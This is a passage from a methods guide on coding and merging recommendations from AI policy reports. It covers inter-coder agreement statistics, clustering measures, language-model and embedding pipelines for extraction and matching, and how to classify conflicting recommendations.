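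Agreement also varies within a step. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), four raters each classified 87 requirements from the EU AI Act. Reliability between pairs of raters ranged from 0.46 to 0.83. The raters agreed most about obligations to keep documents and least about requirements aimed at risks specific to AI, which take more expert judgement to recognise. Each field in a recommendation record therefore needs its own reliability figure, since coders will probably find it easy to agree on the jurisdiction but hard to agree on the triggering condition.

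Mistakes in one step also affect later steps. If one coder splits a paragraph into three records and the other keeps it whole, they have no common list to classify. After testing extraction, the synthesist should give both coders one agreed list of records to classify, then the same pairs to match. Testing each step separately makes the overall process look more reliable than it is. To check the whole process, two coders can independently take one short report from raw text to clusters.

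### Percentage agreement, kappa and alpha

Suppose two coders judge whether the recommendations in each of 100 pairs are the same or different.

| | Coder 2: same | Coder 2: different | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder 1: same | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Coder 1: different | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

Percentage agreement, Po, is the proportion of items to which both coders give the same answer. Here it is 80/100, or 80%.

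Two people answering at random would also agree on some pairs. Each coder answered "same" 30% of the time, so by chance both would answer "same" for 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of pairs and "different" for 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%. Expected agreement, Pe, is therefore 0.58. Cohen's kappa is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the coders achieved:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe) = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

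A gap of this size is common in practice. In *Clinical and healthcare systems-level interventions for postpartum hemorrhage prevention and management*, a systematic review, the two main reviewers agreed on 82% of titles and abstracts (kappa 0.50) and 80% of full texts (kappa 0.56).

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement. Its general form is α = 1 − Do/De, where Do is the observed disagreement and De is the disagreement expected by chance. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, gives a short form for two coders and two categories:

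α = 1 − (n − 1) × d / (s × t)

Here n is the number of judgements (200), d is the number of pairs on which the coders disagree (20), and s and t are the numbers of "same" and "different" judgements (60 and 140). Alpha is 1 − (199 × 20)/(60 × 140), or about 0.53.

Kappa and alpha diverge when one coder merges more readily than the other. If coder 1 had answered "same" and coder 2 "different" in all 20 disagreements, alpha would not change but kappa would rise to 0.55. Kappa estimates chance agreement from how often each coder gives each answer, while alpha pools the two coders' answers. The two are therefore only roughly equivalent for two coders with complete data, although James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, calls them mathematically equivalent in that case. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, show that alpha is nearly identical to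 Scott's pi. They recommend pi or alpha for testing whether other people could reproduce the coding, because a consistent difference between coders is a weakness for that purpose.

Alpha also suits recommendation records better because it allows for more than two coders, missing values and degrees of disagreement. In the strength field, a disagreement between "must" and "consider" can count for more than one between "must" and "should". The coder should treat "not checked" as missing data but "not stated" as a value, because "not stated" is a judgement about the text.

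### When matches are rare

Because most pairs of recommendations don't match, kappa can be much lower than the percentage of pairs on which coders agree. Suppose two coders compare 900 pairs. Each finds seven duplicates, but only four pairs are on both lists. They agree on 894 pairs, or 99.3%, yet kappa is 0.57. Artstein and Poesio show that for a rare category, kappa is close to the share of one coder's positive decisions that the other coder also made, which here is four out of seven.

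Some statisticians think kappa is too low in such cases. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* describes two of their objections. The first is that coders may answer "different" most of the time because they correctly see that most pairs are different, and kappa doesn't reflect this. The second is that kappa models chance as if coders always guessed, which is unrealistic. Gwet's AC1, an alternative to kappa, is less sensitive to imbalance. In *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, AC1 was very close to percentage agreement even where kappa was negative.

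For merging, though, kappa's strictness is useful. AC1 would be about 0.99 for the 900 pairs, but someone who answered "different" every time without reading anything would still agree with either coder on 99.2% of them, and would have a kappa of zero. The simplest remedy is to report the raw counts beside the coefficient, so that readers can see that each coder found seven duplicates and that four were the same. If neither coder finds any duplicates, kappa is undefined because calculating it would mean dividing by zero. This happened to two pairs of reviewers in the haemorrhage review, who agreed to exclude every article in their batches.

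A random sample is a poor way to test matching, because 100 pairs drawn from the 900 would contain about one duplicate. According to Artstein and Poesio, Krippendorff advises that each category should occur often enough to yield at least five agreements by chance. That takes 56 pairs if 30% of them match, and 500 if only 10% do. The synthesist should therefore include likely matches and near-matches in the sample, and should report doing so because the resulting kappa applies to that sample and not to the whole collection.

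### Why the usual cut-offs are conventions

A kappa of 0.52 is "moderate" on Landis and Koch's 1977 scale. Under a stricter convention from content analysis, based on Krippendorff's work, 0.8 is good and values of at least 0.67 allow tentative conclusions, so 0.52 is too low even for those. Krippendorff later called even 0.8 "a pretty low standard". Artstein and Poesio describe choosing an adequate level as "little more than a black art". According to *Assessing agreement on classification tasks*, Krippendorff also held that the acceptable level depends entirely on how the coding will be used.

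It makes sense to require more agreement between coders for matching than for classification, because a wrong merge can attribute to a committee something it never recommended. A misclassified record is still in the database, and a reader may find it through another field.

With only 100 pairs, the usual large-sample approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.34 to 0.71 around the kappa of 0.52, which runs from "fair" to "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale. A codebook that scores 0.52 one month and 0.60 the next has therefore not necessarily improved.

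### Testing where a unit begins and ends

Kappa needs a fixed list of items, but during extraction the coders are still making the list. A common solution is to treat one coder's passages as the reference and count how many the other marked identically. The F1 score is twice that count divided by the sum of the two coders' passage totals.

Paragraph 2.92 of the Australian workplace report, for example, contains three separate requests. Suppose coder 1 makes three records, one for each request, while coder 2 makes two records because they combine the first two requests. Only their records for the third request match, so F1 is 2 × 1/(3 + 2), or 0.4.

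Exact matching counts a passage that starts one word late as a complete miss. Another option is to treat every character as an item and calculate alpha. *Multi-Source (Pre-)Training for Cross-Domain Measurement, Unit and Context Extraction* (2023) used this method over five rounds of annotation. Agreement fell in the third round, mainly because the annotators had different ideas of how long one type of passage should be. Once they had settled this, alpha exceeded 0.67 in the fourth and fifth rounds. However, if the only labels are "recommendation" and "not a recommendation", this method treats two coders who mark the same text as agreeing perfectly, even if one divides it into three records and the other keeps it as one.

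Mathet, Widlöcher and Métivier offer a more complete solution in *The Unified and Holistic Method Gamma (γ) for Inter-Annotator Agreement Measure*. Gamma finds the best alignment between the two coders' units, then measures disagreement about both position and label, correcting for chance. It takes a lot of computation, and James notes that neither gamma nor F1 has a standard scale for interpreting scores. For a few reports, F1 and a list of the paragraphs that the coders split differently are probably enough, and the list is more useful than F1 for fixing the codebook.

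### Scoring a whole set of clusters

Coders who agree on most individual pairs can still produce different clusters, because one wrong match can join two large groups. Comparing whole clusterings requires a reference, usually the version the coders settled on after discussing their disagreements.

Take five records:

1. Developers give independent evaluators meaningful access (UK).
2. Evaluators work inside laboratories (Australia).
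3. Experts inside laboratories report incidents to the government (Australia).
4. Developers report critical incidents within 48 hours (California).
5. Developers report incidents and near misses (UK).

Suppose the reference clusters are {1, 2, 3} for outside scrutiny and {4, 5} for reporting. If a coder notices that record 3 also involves reporting and groups it with records 4 and 5, the clusters become {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5}.

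*Pairwise precision* is the share of the coder's matched pairs that are also in the reference. *Pairwise recall* is the share of the reference's pairs that the coder found. The coder matched 1–2, 3–4, 3–5 and 4–5, while the reference has 1–2, 1–3, 2–3 and 4–5. Two pairs are in both lists, so precision and recall are both 2/4, or 0.5.

The *B-cubed* measure calculates precision and recall for each record, then averages them. A record's precision is the share of records in its coder cluster, including itself, that are also in its reference cluster. For records 1 to 5, precision is 1, 1, 1/3, 2/3 and 2/3, which averages 0.73. A record's recall is the share of records in its reference cluster, including itself, that the coder also put in its cluster. Recall is 2/3, 2/3, 1/3, 1 and 1, which also averages 0.73.

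| Coder's clusters | Pairwise precision | Pairwise recall | B-cubed precision | B-cubed recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} {3, 4, 5} | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| All five together | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| All five separate | Undefined | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

Merging too much lowers precision, and merging too little lowers recall. Pairwise precision and recall depend heavily on large clusters, since a cluster of 20 contributes 190 pairs and a cluster of two contributes one. B-cubed gives every record equal weight and includes records that match nothing, which are common in advisory reports. *On the evaluation potential of quality functions in community detection* (2015) cites a comparison by Amigó and colleagues in which B-cubed was the only common measure to satisfy all their criteria. Amigó and colleagues also extended B-cubed to overlapping clusters, which the synthesist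 needs if a record such as number 3 can belong to two clusters.

Published B-cubed scores are not always comparable, because the measure has more than one version. The version in *How to Evaluate Entity Resolution Systems* (2024) gives each reference cluster equal weight, so a recommendation that only one body made counts as much as a cluster of ten recommendations.

### Coding, adjudicating and revising

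The test only works if the coders are independent, which affects the order of the steps:

1. **Pilot.** The coders try the draft codebook on one short report, discuss every disagreement and clarify the rules.
2. **Code independently.** The synthesist freezes the codebook, and the coders work without consulting each other.
3. **Measure and adjudicate.** The synthesist calculates agreement from the original answers. Only then do the coders discuss their differences and choose a final answer.
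4. **Revise.** The coders rewrite the rules that caused repeated disagreement.
5. **Test on unseen reports.** They apply the revised codebook to documents that played no part in writing it.

*Mapping the Authorized Boundary* (2026), a study of Australian universities' rules on generative AI, followed the early steps closely. After the pilot, it clarified four coding rules, including one on when an ambiguous policy could count as "indeterminate". The second coder then worked without seeing the first coder's classifications, reasons or confidence ratings.

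Krippendorff's standard, as Artstein and Poesio summarise it, requires three or more coders who are chosen by stated criteria and follow written instructions. Coders who have worked together for years can agree even if the instructions are poor, because they know what the project is for. At least one coder in the final test should therefore not have helped write the codebook.

Discussion will not resolve every case. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026), three coders discussed their disagreements using a shared set of evidence, and chose the more conservative code where they still disagreed. When merging recommendations, the conservative choice is to keep the records separate. The log should include the coders' original answers as well as the final one.

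After the pilot, coders still need to test the codebook on a report they did not use to develop it. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) treats agreement in its own pilot only as evidence that coders can apply the scheme. A codebook built from the British, Californian and Australian reports of late 2026 could be tested on the September report of the Joint Committee on Human Rights, for example. If the coders revise the rules again after that test, they need another unseen report.

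### Repeating the synthesis with stricter and looser merging

A reliability coefficient does not show whether coders' disagreements affect the conclusions. The synthesist can check this by repeating the analysis under different merging rules, for example on the small set of incident reporting proposals from the UK committee, California's panel, the Australian committee and the Rapid Review. The strict rule merges only duplicates, the main rule merges records that would all implement the same summary statement, and the loose rule also includes advice to "consider" a measure.

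| | Strict | Main | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct proposals | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Most report families behind one proposal | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| What those families support | Their own version of reporting | A legal duty to report serious incidents | At least considering such a duty |
| Families that support a 48-hour limit | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last row is the same under every rule, so the synthesist can report without qualification that only California's panel supports 48 hours. The claim that three families agree on a legal duty depends on the main rule, so the synthesist should state that rule alongside it. The loose rule gives the largest count but for the weakest proposal, so quoting "four families" without explaining what they support would be misleading.

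Repeating the analysis with each coder's clusters from before adjudication is also worthwhile, because it shows whether the coders' disagreements change the list of widely supported proposals. If both sets of clusters produce the same list, the disagreement behind a kappa of 0.52 may have done little harm, but if the lists differ, it matters whatever the kappa is.

### Agreement on a poor category

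Coding is reliable when different coders get the same result, and valid when that result captures what the synthesist wanted to measure. If coders disagree, at least one of them is wrong, but they can also all agree on a wrong result. Artstein and Poesio compare coders who do this to two witnesses who share a prejudice.

Saeri and colleagues found that the "risk management" category in their MIT mitigation taxonomy overlaps with the categories for safety decision frameworks, risk disclosure and post-deployment monitoring. They also acknowledge that their method could reproduce confusions already in the literature. Two coders could reach a kappa of 1 by putting anything with the word "risk" in this category, but the category would still combine different actions. Narrower categories might lower kappa and be more useful, so a synthesist should not choose a codebook by its kappa alone.

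Checking validity requires evidence from outside the coding team. *TACT* (2026), a procedure for coding with several language models, has researchers code a held-out sample without seeing the models' consensus, in case it is wrong. A synthesist could also ask committee staff whether a record reflects what the committee meant, or check the record against the government's reply. If the British government accepts a duty to report incidents but refuses to include near misses, a record that combines the two is too coarse, even if the coders produced it consistently.

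James warns that expert groups with similar backgrounds can reach high agreement while amplifying shared biases. A coder who has worked on AI policy for a developer and one who has campaigned for stricter rules will probably agree less often than two colleagues, but when they do agree that two recommendations are the same, their judgment is more credible.

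## Using language models to extract, classify and match

The number of possible matches grows much faster than the number of recommendations. A collection of n records has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 19,900 for the earlier example of 200 records and about 11.4 million for 4,784. At a minute per pair, one person would need about eight weeks for the smaller collection and about a century for the larger.

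In 2025 the White House asked the public for ideas for an AI Action Plan and received 10,068 submissions. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, used AI to turn them into a searchable database. According to IFP's *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), about 93% of the submissions came from individuals, and most of those were very short and had little substance. IFP therefore concentrated on 721 submissions from organisations, which contained 4,784 recommendations.

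The late-2026 reports on frontier AI are a much smaller job. People could do all of it by hand, so a language model is worth using only if checking its output takes less time.

### From report text to clusters

A typical pipeline has seven steps:

1. A language model reads each report with the codebook and returns draft records, each with an exact quotation from the source.
2. The model suggests categories for each record.
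3. An embedding model converts each record into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
4. A program compares these lists and picks out the pairs that are most alike.
5. A language model applies the two-way test to those pairs.
6. A program groups matching records into clusters.
7. People review the clusters and check samples of what the earlier steps discarded.

A computer can compare two lists of numbers almost instantly, so a program can check millions of pairs and pass only the likely matches to the slower language model.

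### Extraction with quoted source text

The quotation is easy to check. A program searches the report for it, ignoring line breaks, and rejects any record whose quotation is not there. This catches invented passages, but a record can have an accurate quotation and a wrong value in another field. For example, a model might correctly quote the Rapid Review's advice to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting" and then enter "should" under strength.

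Long reports may also need to be divided before a model reads them. In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) cut policies into 200-word pieces that overlapped by 50 words, because the sections of bills vary too much in length. That suited their purpose of measuring what each policy emphasises, but it would be risky for extraction. For example, a cut just below the opening phrase of paragraph 2.92 in the Australian workplace report would leave its three requests without an addressee. The overlap reduces this risk, but the model may then extract the same recommendation twice. Dividing a report at its numbered paragraphs is safer.

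While building their database of 831 mitigations, Saeri and colleagues compared the mitigations that language models extracted from each document with those that an author extracted by hand. The models sometimes invented mitigations, combined separate ones or left some out, and the team decided that it could not rely on them to automate the task. Its account of the trial gives no error rates, so readers cannot tell how often the models made these errors. Omissions are the hardest to find, because a missing mitigation leaves no record in the database to check.

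A later trial, reported in *From Policy Documents to Structured Survey Responses* (Cole, Deschryvere and colleagues, 2026), had better results on an easier task. Language models answered survey questions using policy documents from several countries, and a second model checked whether the answers were relevant and supported by evidence. Agreement with people's answers was 84–95% on structured indicators. In free-text answers, the models tended to describe procedures in more detail than people did.

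The trial's percentages may be too optimistic for extraction, because a survey has a fixed list of questions, while someone extracting recommendations first has to find them and decide where each one ends. Some of the agreement could also be due to chance.

IFP's announcement gives no accuracy figures for the extraction or clustering. The database can still help people find policy ideas, as IFP intended. But counts from it, such as the 605 recommendations on collecting evidence of AI risks, have an unknown margin of error.

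### Classification under human review

Saeri and colleagues found models more useful for classification. The models recommended a category for each mitigation and gave a reason, and an author accepted or changed the category. A reviewer can reject a bad category in seconds because they can see both the record and the definition. However, someone who sees the model's answer first may accept a category they would not have chosen themselves, so the acceptance rate does not measure inter-coder agreement.

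Researchers from MIT and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) wanted to classify more than 950 documents from the AGORA archive by risk, sector and actor for *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, 2025). They compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, according to CSET, and chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify the rest. Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* that the pilot covered cost as well as reliability, and that all six documents came from US jurisdictions. Six documents may be enough to rule out a poor model, but they are too few to show how often the chosen model would misclassify unusual texts, such as dissenting reports.

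By April 2026 the project covered more than 1,000 documents, according to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026). The team had also replaced its five-point coverage scale with a three-point one it considered more reliable, and rewritten the prompts to make the model less overconfident. Learn By Doing With Steven's newsletter summary of the update, also titled *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, describes both changes.

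On the new scale, a document scores 1 if it never mentions a risk, 2 if it mentions the risk briefly without specific measures, and 3 if it describes explicit measures, usually in a paragraph or more. A coarser scale gives raters fewer ways to disagree, so higher agreement would not by itself show that the model interpreted documents better.

In its *AI Governance Map*, the MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that the model still over-attributes coverage of risks when a document contains governance-related language. The problem is worst for the risk of governance failure. Under the project's rules, a document that only describes governance structures should not count as covering this risk, but the Initiative thinks the model handles the category too poorly for the result to be usable. According to the newsletter summary, the model also has trouble distinguishing deployment from the operation and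 monitoring that follow it.

Both weaknesses matter for advisory reports, because almost every page is about governance and the stage field requires the coder to separate public release from later use. When the MIT AI Risk Initiative published results from its March 2026 snapshot, it said a systematic validation study was still under way and that it was using spot-checks in the meantime. Hung and colleagues were still asking for more extensive validation in September.

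In July 2026, Carvão and colleagues compared six commercial models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1 and Kimi K2.5. Each model scored policies from 0 to 100 on 31 criteria, grouped under antitrust, industrial policy, national security, civil and human rights, and safety and security. The team compared these scores with those from its own system, which measures how similar a policy's text is to each criterion's definition.

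For the EU's Digital Markets Act, the team's system scored antitrust at 50 and industrial policy at 39, while Gemini scored them at 100 and 2.5, and Grok at 100 and 0. For the AI provisions of a US defence bill, the team's system scored national security at 60 and antitrust at 49, while DeepSeek scored them at 39 and 0.

Carvão and colleagues conclude that commercial models concentrate on a document's main subject and miss its secondary ones. But the reference scores did not come from human coders, so the trial cannot show which scores are right. A score of 49 for antitrust seems high for a defence bill, and the team acknowledges that its method may compress scores into a narrow range. The trial is better evidence that models given the same prompt can disagree. Changing models halfway through a synthesis could therefore change the categories too.

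### Embeddings and cosine similarity

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a piece of text. An embedding model produces similar lists for texts that people use in similar contexts, so "auditing" and "independent evaluation" should end up close together even though they share no words. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists, a and b, point in the same direction:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

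The top of the fraction multiplies the lists number by number and adds the results. The bottom multiplies their lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. A result of 1 means the lists point in the same direction, and 0 means they are unrelated by this measure.

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show the calculation. Suppose record A is (3, 4, 0), B is (4, 3, 0) and C is (0, 3, 4). Each has a length of 5, so the product of any two lengths is 25. The dot product of A and B is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 + 0 × 0 = 24, so their similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. For A and C it is 12/25, or 0.48. A program would therefore suggest A and B as a possible match before A and C.

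### What a high similarity score can hide

*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example of how cosine similarity can mislead. Two long sentences about research grants differed only in that funding "may be available" in one and "may very well be available" in the other. Their similarity was 0.96. Negating one of the sentences raised the similarity to 0.98, so any threshold low enough to match the harmless rewording would also match the reversal.

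Other embedding models have similar trouble. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multiple Tasks in Bioinformatics NLP with Prompting* (2025), the text most similar to a reference answer, after a language model's conclusion, was the answer's own negation. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) traces part of the problem to how researchers define semantic similarity, which depends mainly on topic and leaves out negation. These examples do not show how often embeddings fail, but the problem is relevant to advisory reports, which contain many sentences on the same topic that differ in a few important words.

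| What differs | First recommendation | Second recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | Developers should report critical incidents within 48 hours | Developers should report critical incidents within 15 days |
| Actor | Developers should be able to shut down their models | The state should be able to shut down developers' models |
| Negation | Developers should have to report near misses | Developers should not have to report near misses |
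| Strength | The government should introduce a reporting duty | The government should consider introducing a reporting duty |

All four pairs would probably score highly, but none are duplicates. Carvão and colleagues describe this limit in their own system, whose scores show whether a policy covers a topic but not whether a provision promotes, restricts or exempts it.

Even topics can be hard to separate by similarity score. Carvão and colleagues selected 20 documents as models of safety and security policy, but their system gave these documents a slightly higher average score for national security (54.7) than for safety and security (53.3). They attribute this to overlap between the two subjects, since both include cybersecurity. They may be right, but scores that barely distinguish these subjects are unlikely to tell one reporting duty from another.

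### Choosing which pairs to read closely

A similarity threshold should therefore be used only to choose which pairs to examine more closely. There is no standard value, because embedding models spread their scores differently. Carvão and colleagues compared policies against short definitions, and most of their scores fell between 40 and 65 on a 100-point scale, so a threshold of 80 would have excluded nearly everything. Pairs of recommendations would probably score higher, but a synthesist still has to set the threshold using their own material.

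Suppose a collection of 200 records contains 40 pairs of duplicates, and the synthesist tries three thresholds. The figures are invented.

| Threshold | Pairs selected | Duplicates among them | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 60 | 18 | 30% | 45% |
| 0.80 | 400 | 34 | 9% | 85% |
| 0.70 | 2,000 | 39 | 2% | 98% |

The lowest threshold is the best choice here despite its very poor precision, because later steps can remove false matches but can't recover missed duplicates. It also cuts the number of pairs to check by 90%, from 19,900 to 2,000.

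The true number of duplicates in a new collection is unknown, so the synthesist has to estimate recall from known duplicate pairs. Interim and final reports from the same inquiry are a good source of these. Selecting each record's ten nearest neighbours, whatever their similarity scores, also helps because an unusually worded recommendation may score low against everything. California's "kill switch" and the British power to "suspend services" could be a matching pair with a low score.

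Sorting records by topic first reduces the number of pairs to compare, but a large topic can still contain many. IFP sorted its recommendations into 20 topics, and the 605 on evidence of risks still make 182,710 pairs. Some recommendations have several topics, so the program has to avoid counting the same pair twice.

### Asking a model to apply the two-way test

For each selected pair, the language model should receive both quotations, both sets of fields and the codebook's definitions. The prompt should present the test's two questions separately, because a single question such as "Are these the same?" encourages the model to answer "yes" for any two recommendations on incident reporting. The model then names one of the five relations and quotes the words that determine which relation applies.

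RAND, an American research organisation, used a similar approach in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports*, which tested whether language models could judge claims about policy. The researchers replaced "true" and "false" with finer categories, which they considered closer to real policy analysis.

Even an accurate model produces many false matches when duplicates are rare. Suppose it correctly judges 95% of duplicates and 95% of other pairs, the top of the range Cole and colleagues found for survey answers. If it read all 19,900 pairs in the invented collection, it would find 38 of the 40 duplicates but also report about 990 false ones. If it read only the 2,000 selected pairs, it would find 37 duplicates and report about 98 false ones.

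A person could review those 135 pairs in a day or two. The real result would probably be worse, because the selected pairs look the most alike and are therefore the hardest to judge.

The synthesist can test a model's consistency without human coding by presenting each pair of recommendations in both orders. "Equal" should stay the same when A and B are swapped, and "subset" should become "superset". If the answers conflict, a person reviews the pair. A model can still be consistently wrong, and a second model may make the same mistake.

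### From matches to clusters

Clustering algorithms differ in how they treat a record that matches only part of a group. In the earlier example of chaining, proposal A is California's 48-hour reporting limit, B is incident reporting by experts inside Australian laboratories, and C is access for evaluators in Britain. Suppose the cut-off is 0.80 and the similarity is 0.86 between A and B, 0.84 between B and C, and 0.61 between A and C.

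*Single linkage* adds a record to a cluster if it matches any member, so it would group all three. *Complete linkage* requires a match with every member, so it would join A and B but leave C out. *Average linkage* uses the record's mean similarity to the members, which for C is (0.84 + 0.61)/2, or about 0.73, so it would also leave C out.

Complete linkage is the safest of the three for merging recommendations, but it would still wrongly match A and B if the program used these similarity scores. The program should use the relations from the two-way test instead.

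Some methods also need the number of clusters in advance. Carvão and colleagues used ten topics for each policy area because that was the largest number of criteria in any of their rubrics. Using the same number makes areas easier to compare, but someone merging recommendations is trying to find out how many distinct proposals there are. Fixing the number could force different proposals together or split identical ones.

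*Uncovering AI Governance Themes in EU Policies using BERTopic and Thematic Analysis* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2025) tested automatic clustering on eight EU documents. The BERTopic program grouped sentences with similar embeddings and listed each group's typical words. It produced 227 clusters, and experts found about 14% of them too incoherent to interpret. Some of the others covered more than one theme. The team had already coded two of the documents by hand, so it could compare the clusters with those codes.

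An incoherent cluster is easy to spot, but one that combines two different reporting duties would look sensible to someone reading a list of its typical words.

IFP tried to group recommendations that "called for fundamentally similar actions", but its published summaries suggest that the groups are too broad for their recommendations to count as duplicates. One theme covers testing by developers "and/or third-party auditors", although a government could require either without the other. Another covers "requiring/allowing" laboratories and researchers to disclose security breaches and malfunctions, which combines a duty with a permission. The groups may be narrower than their summaries, but readers cannot tell from the summaries how many organisations wanted mandatory reporting.

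### Which models the trials tested

| Trial | Task | Models | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | Extraction and classification | From 2025 or earlier | Authors' own extraction and review | Unreliable extraction; useful suggestions for categories |
| MIT and CSET pilot | Classification | Five, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Six people, on six documents | Claude Sonnet 4.5 performed best; later over-attributed coverage |
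| Carvão and colleagues | Scoring by topic | Six, including GPT-5.2 | An embedding system | Models disagreed; no human reference |
| Cole and colleagues | Survey answers | No newer than September 2026 | People's answers | 84–95% agreement on structured indicators |

Every model in the table dates from late 2025, and developers have since released more capable ones. Even the July and September 2026 papers by Carvão and Hung used these older models. The errors that Saeri and colleagues found in their trial may well be rarer now, so it is worth testing a new model on extraction before ruling it out.

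None of the four trials measured whether a model can tell a duplicate recommendation from one that merely overlaps with another. A newer model might do this very well, but its scores on other tasks would not be enough to show it. Testing the model on about 100 pairs that people have already judged would be more informative than any of the published results.

### Checks for each step

| Step | Likely error | Check |
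|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Invented passage | Search the report for the exact quotation |
| Extraction | Omitted or combined recommendations | A person extracts several chapters without seeing the model's records |
| Filling in fields | Wrong actor, deadline or strength | A person compares the fields with the quotation |
| Classification | Too many records in a broad category | A person classifies a sample without seeing the model's answers |
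| Selecting pairs | Duplicates fall below the threshold | Count how many known duplicates the program selects |
| Judging pairs | The model misses a small but important difference | Reverse the order, and test pairs with one deliberate change |
| Clustering | Chained matches | Compare the least similar members and check each against the summary |

The synthesist can easily create test pairs by copying a real record and changing "48 hours" to "15 days", inserting "not", or replacing the developer with a regulator. Because they know the correct relation between each original and its altered copy, they can measure how often the model identifies it correctly for each kind of change.

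Known duplicates are also a better test of the threshold than a random sample of the pairs the program discarded. If a person reads 300 of the 17,900 discarded pairs and finds no duplicates, the duplicate rate among all discarded pairs could still be as high as about 1% at the 95% confidence level, or roughly 180 missed duplicates.

Reviewers should read every proposed merge. They can also use a model to challenge their own decisions. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026) recommends having experts question a model's first synthesis and also suggests using models to question human interpretations. A model could look for the most important difference between the recommendations in each cluster that reviewers have approved, and quote the evidence for it.

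The database should show which records and matches a person has checked. AGORA does this for its machine-written summaries, flagging them prominently until an annotator has reviewed them, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation*. The synthesist should also store the model's exact version, the prompt and the date with each result, and repeat the tests whenever the model or the prompt changes.

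## Finding recommendations that contradict each other

The two-way test sorts pairs of recommendations by how much content they share, so the coder has to ask another question to find contradictions. The test would give a duty to report near misses and a ban on any such duty the relation "none", the same relation it would give two recommendations on unrelated subjects.

### Could the actors carry out both?

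Two recommendations, A and B, contradict each other if the actors could not fully carry out both in the same place and circumstances. In the notation of the two-way test, this is S(A) ∩ S(B) = ∅. The easiest way to check is to try to describe one law or arrangement that satisfies both. If the coder can describe one, the recommendations do not contradict each other, however different they look.

A developer can often follow two recommendations that seem to conflict. For example, a developer that reports an incident within 48 hours also meets a 15-day limit. Two time limits conflict only if one is a minimum. The 48-hour limit would conflict with a recommendation that developers spend at least 72 hours confirming the facts before they report.

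Britain and the United States can each follow their own advisers, so recommendations to different governments would conflict only if they were addressed to the same government. The coder replaces names with roles, as before, and marks any conflict this reveals as "transposed". Conflicts between recommendations to the same government are "live", because that government will have to choose between them.

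The circumstances matter because two recommendations may conflict for some AI systems and not for others. The record should say which.

### Four kinds of conflict

| Kind | What the coder finds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | One recommendation requires what the other forbids | Create a new AI regulator, or do not |
| Over who holds a power | Both want the power to exist, but each reserves it for a different body | Ministers or a regulator decide which risks are acceptable |
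| Over priority or funding | Each is possible alone, but they need the same money, staff or parliamentary time | Fund a new regulator or the existing ones |
| Over facts | The findings behind the recommendations disagree | Regulation slows the spread of AI, or speeds it up |

Direct conflicts are rare because committees seldom advise a government against doing something. The Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the British Prime Minister on ethical standards, came close in 2020. It argued that a new AI regulator would overlap with existing ones and concluded that "the UK does not need a new regulator", according to Legal Futures' *Standards committee backs AI “regulatory assurance body”*. It preferred a central body to advise the existing regulators. Six years later, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a new regulator. The government cannot follow both recommendations,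 but the first committee might have changed its mind since 2020.

Two recommendations that give the same power to different bodies usually contradict each other only if at least one uses a word such as "single", "only" or "sole". Otherwise, the bodies can often share the power.

Conflicts over funding are harder to see because the recommendations may not mention money. In February 2026 regulators told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that statutory powers would not be enough without more funding, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. At least 13 British regulators already have responsibilities relating to AI. A new regulator would probably compete with them, and with the AI Security Institute, for the same few specialists.

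Comparing recommendations in pairs can miss a conflict among three or more. Suppose a ministry has £100 million and receives three proposals that cost £40 million each. The ministry can afford any two, so no pair conflicts, but all three together cost £120 million.

When reports disagree about facts, their findings conflict, but their recommendations may still be compatible. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argues that AI will not spread through the British economy unless people trust it, so safeguards should help growth. *AI & Human Rights* (Ludlam, Beard and O’Connor, 2026) notes that some people in the technology sector fear too much regulation would stifle innovation. More evidence could settle part of this dispute, so a comparison should store findings separately and link them to the recommendations that depend on them.

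### Powers to halt training or deployment

The British and Californian reports both recommend that a public authority be able to stop a dangerous AI system. The table compares the two powers, based on summaries of the reports.

| Field | UK committee | California report |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | A new regulator | State officials; which office is not checked |
| Trigger | High-risk training or testing, for a pause; risks that cannot be controlled, for a suspension | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing control |
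| Scope | Training, testing, deployment and running services | A model, including its training, its agents and access to it |
| Effect during an appeal | Not checked | The order applies unless a court suspends it |
| Appeal | A right of challenge, with no details | Court review; the developer can ask for a temporary injunction |
| Limits | Not checked | The least restrictive measure that removes the threat, lifted once the danger has passed |

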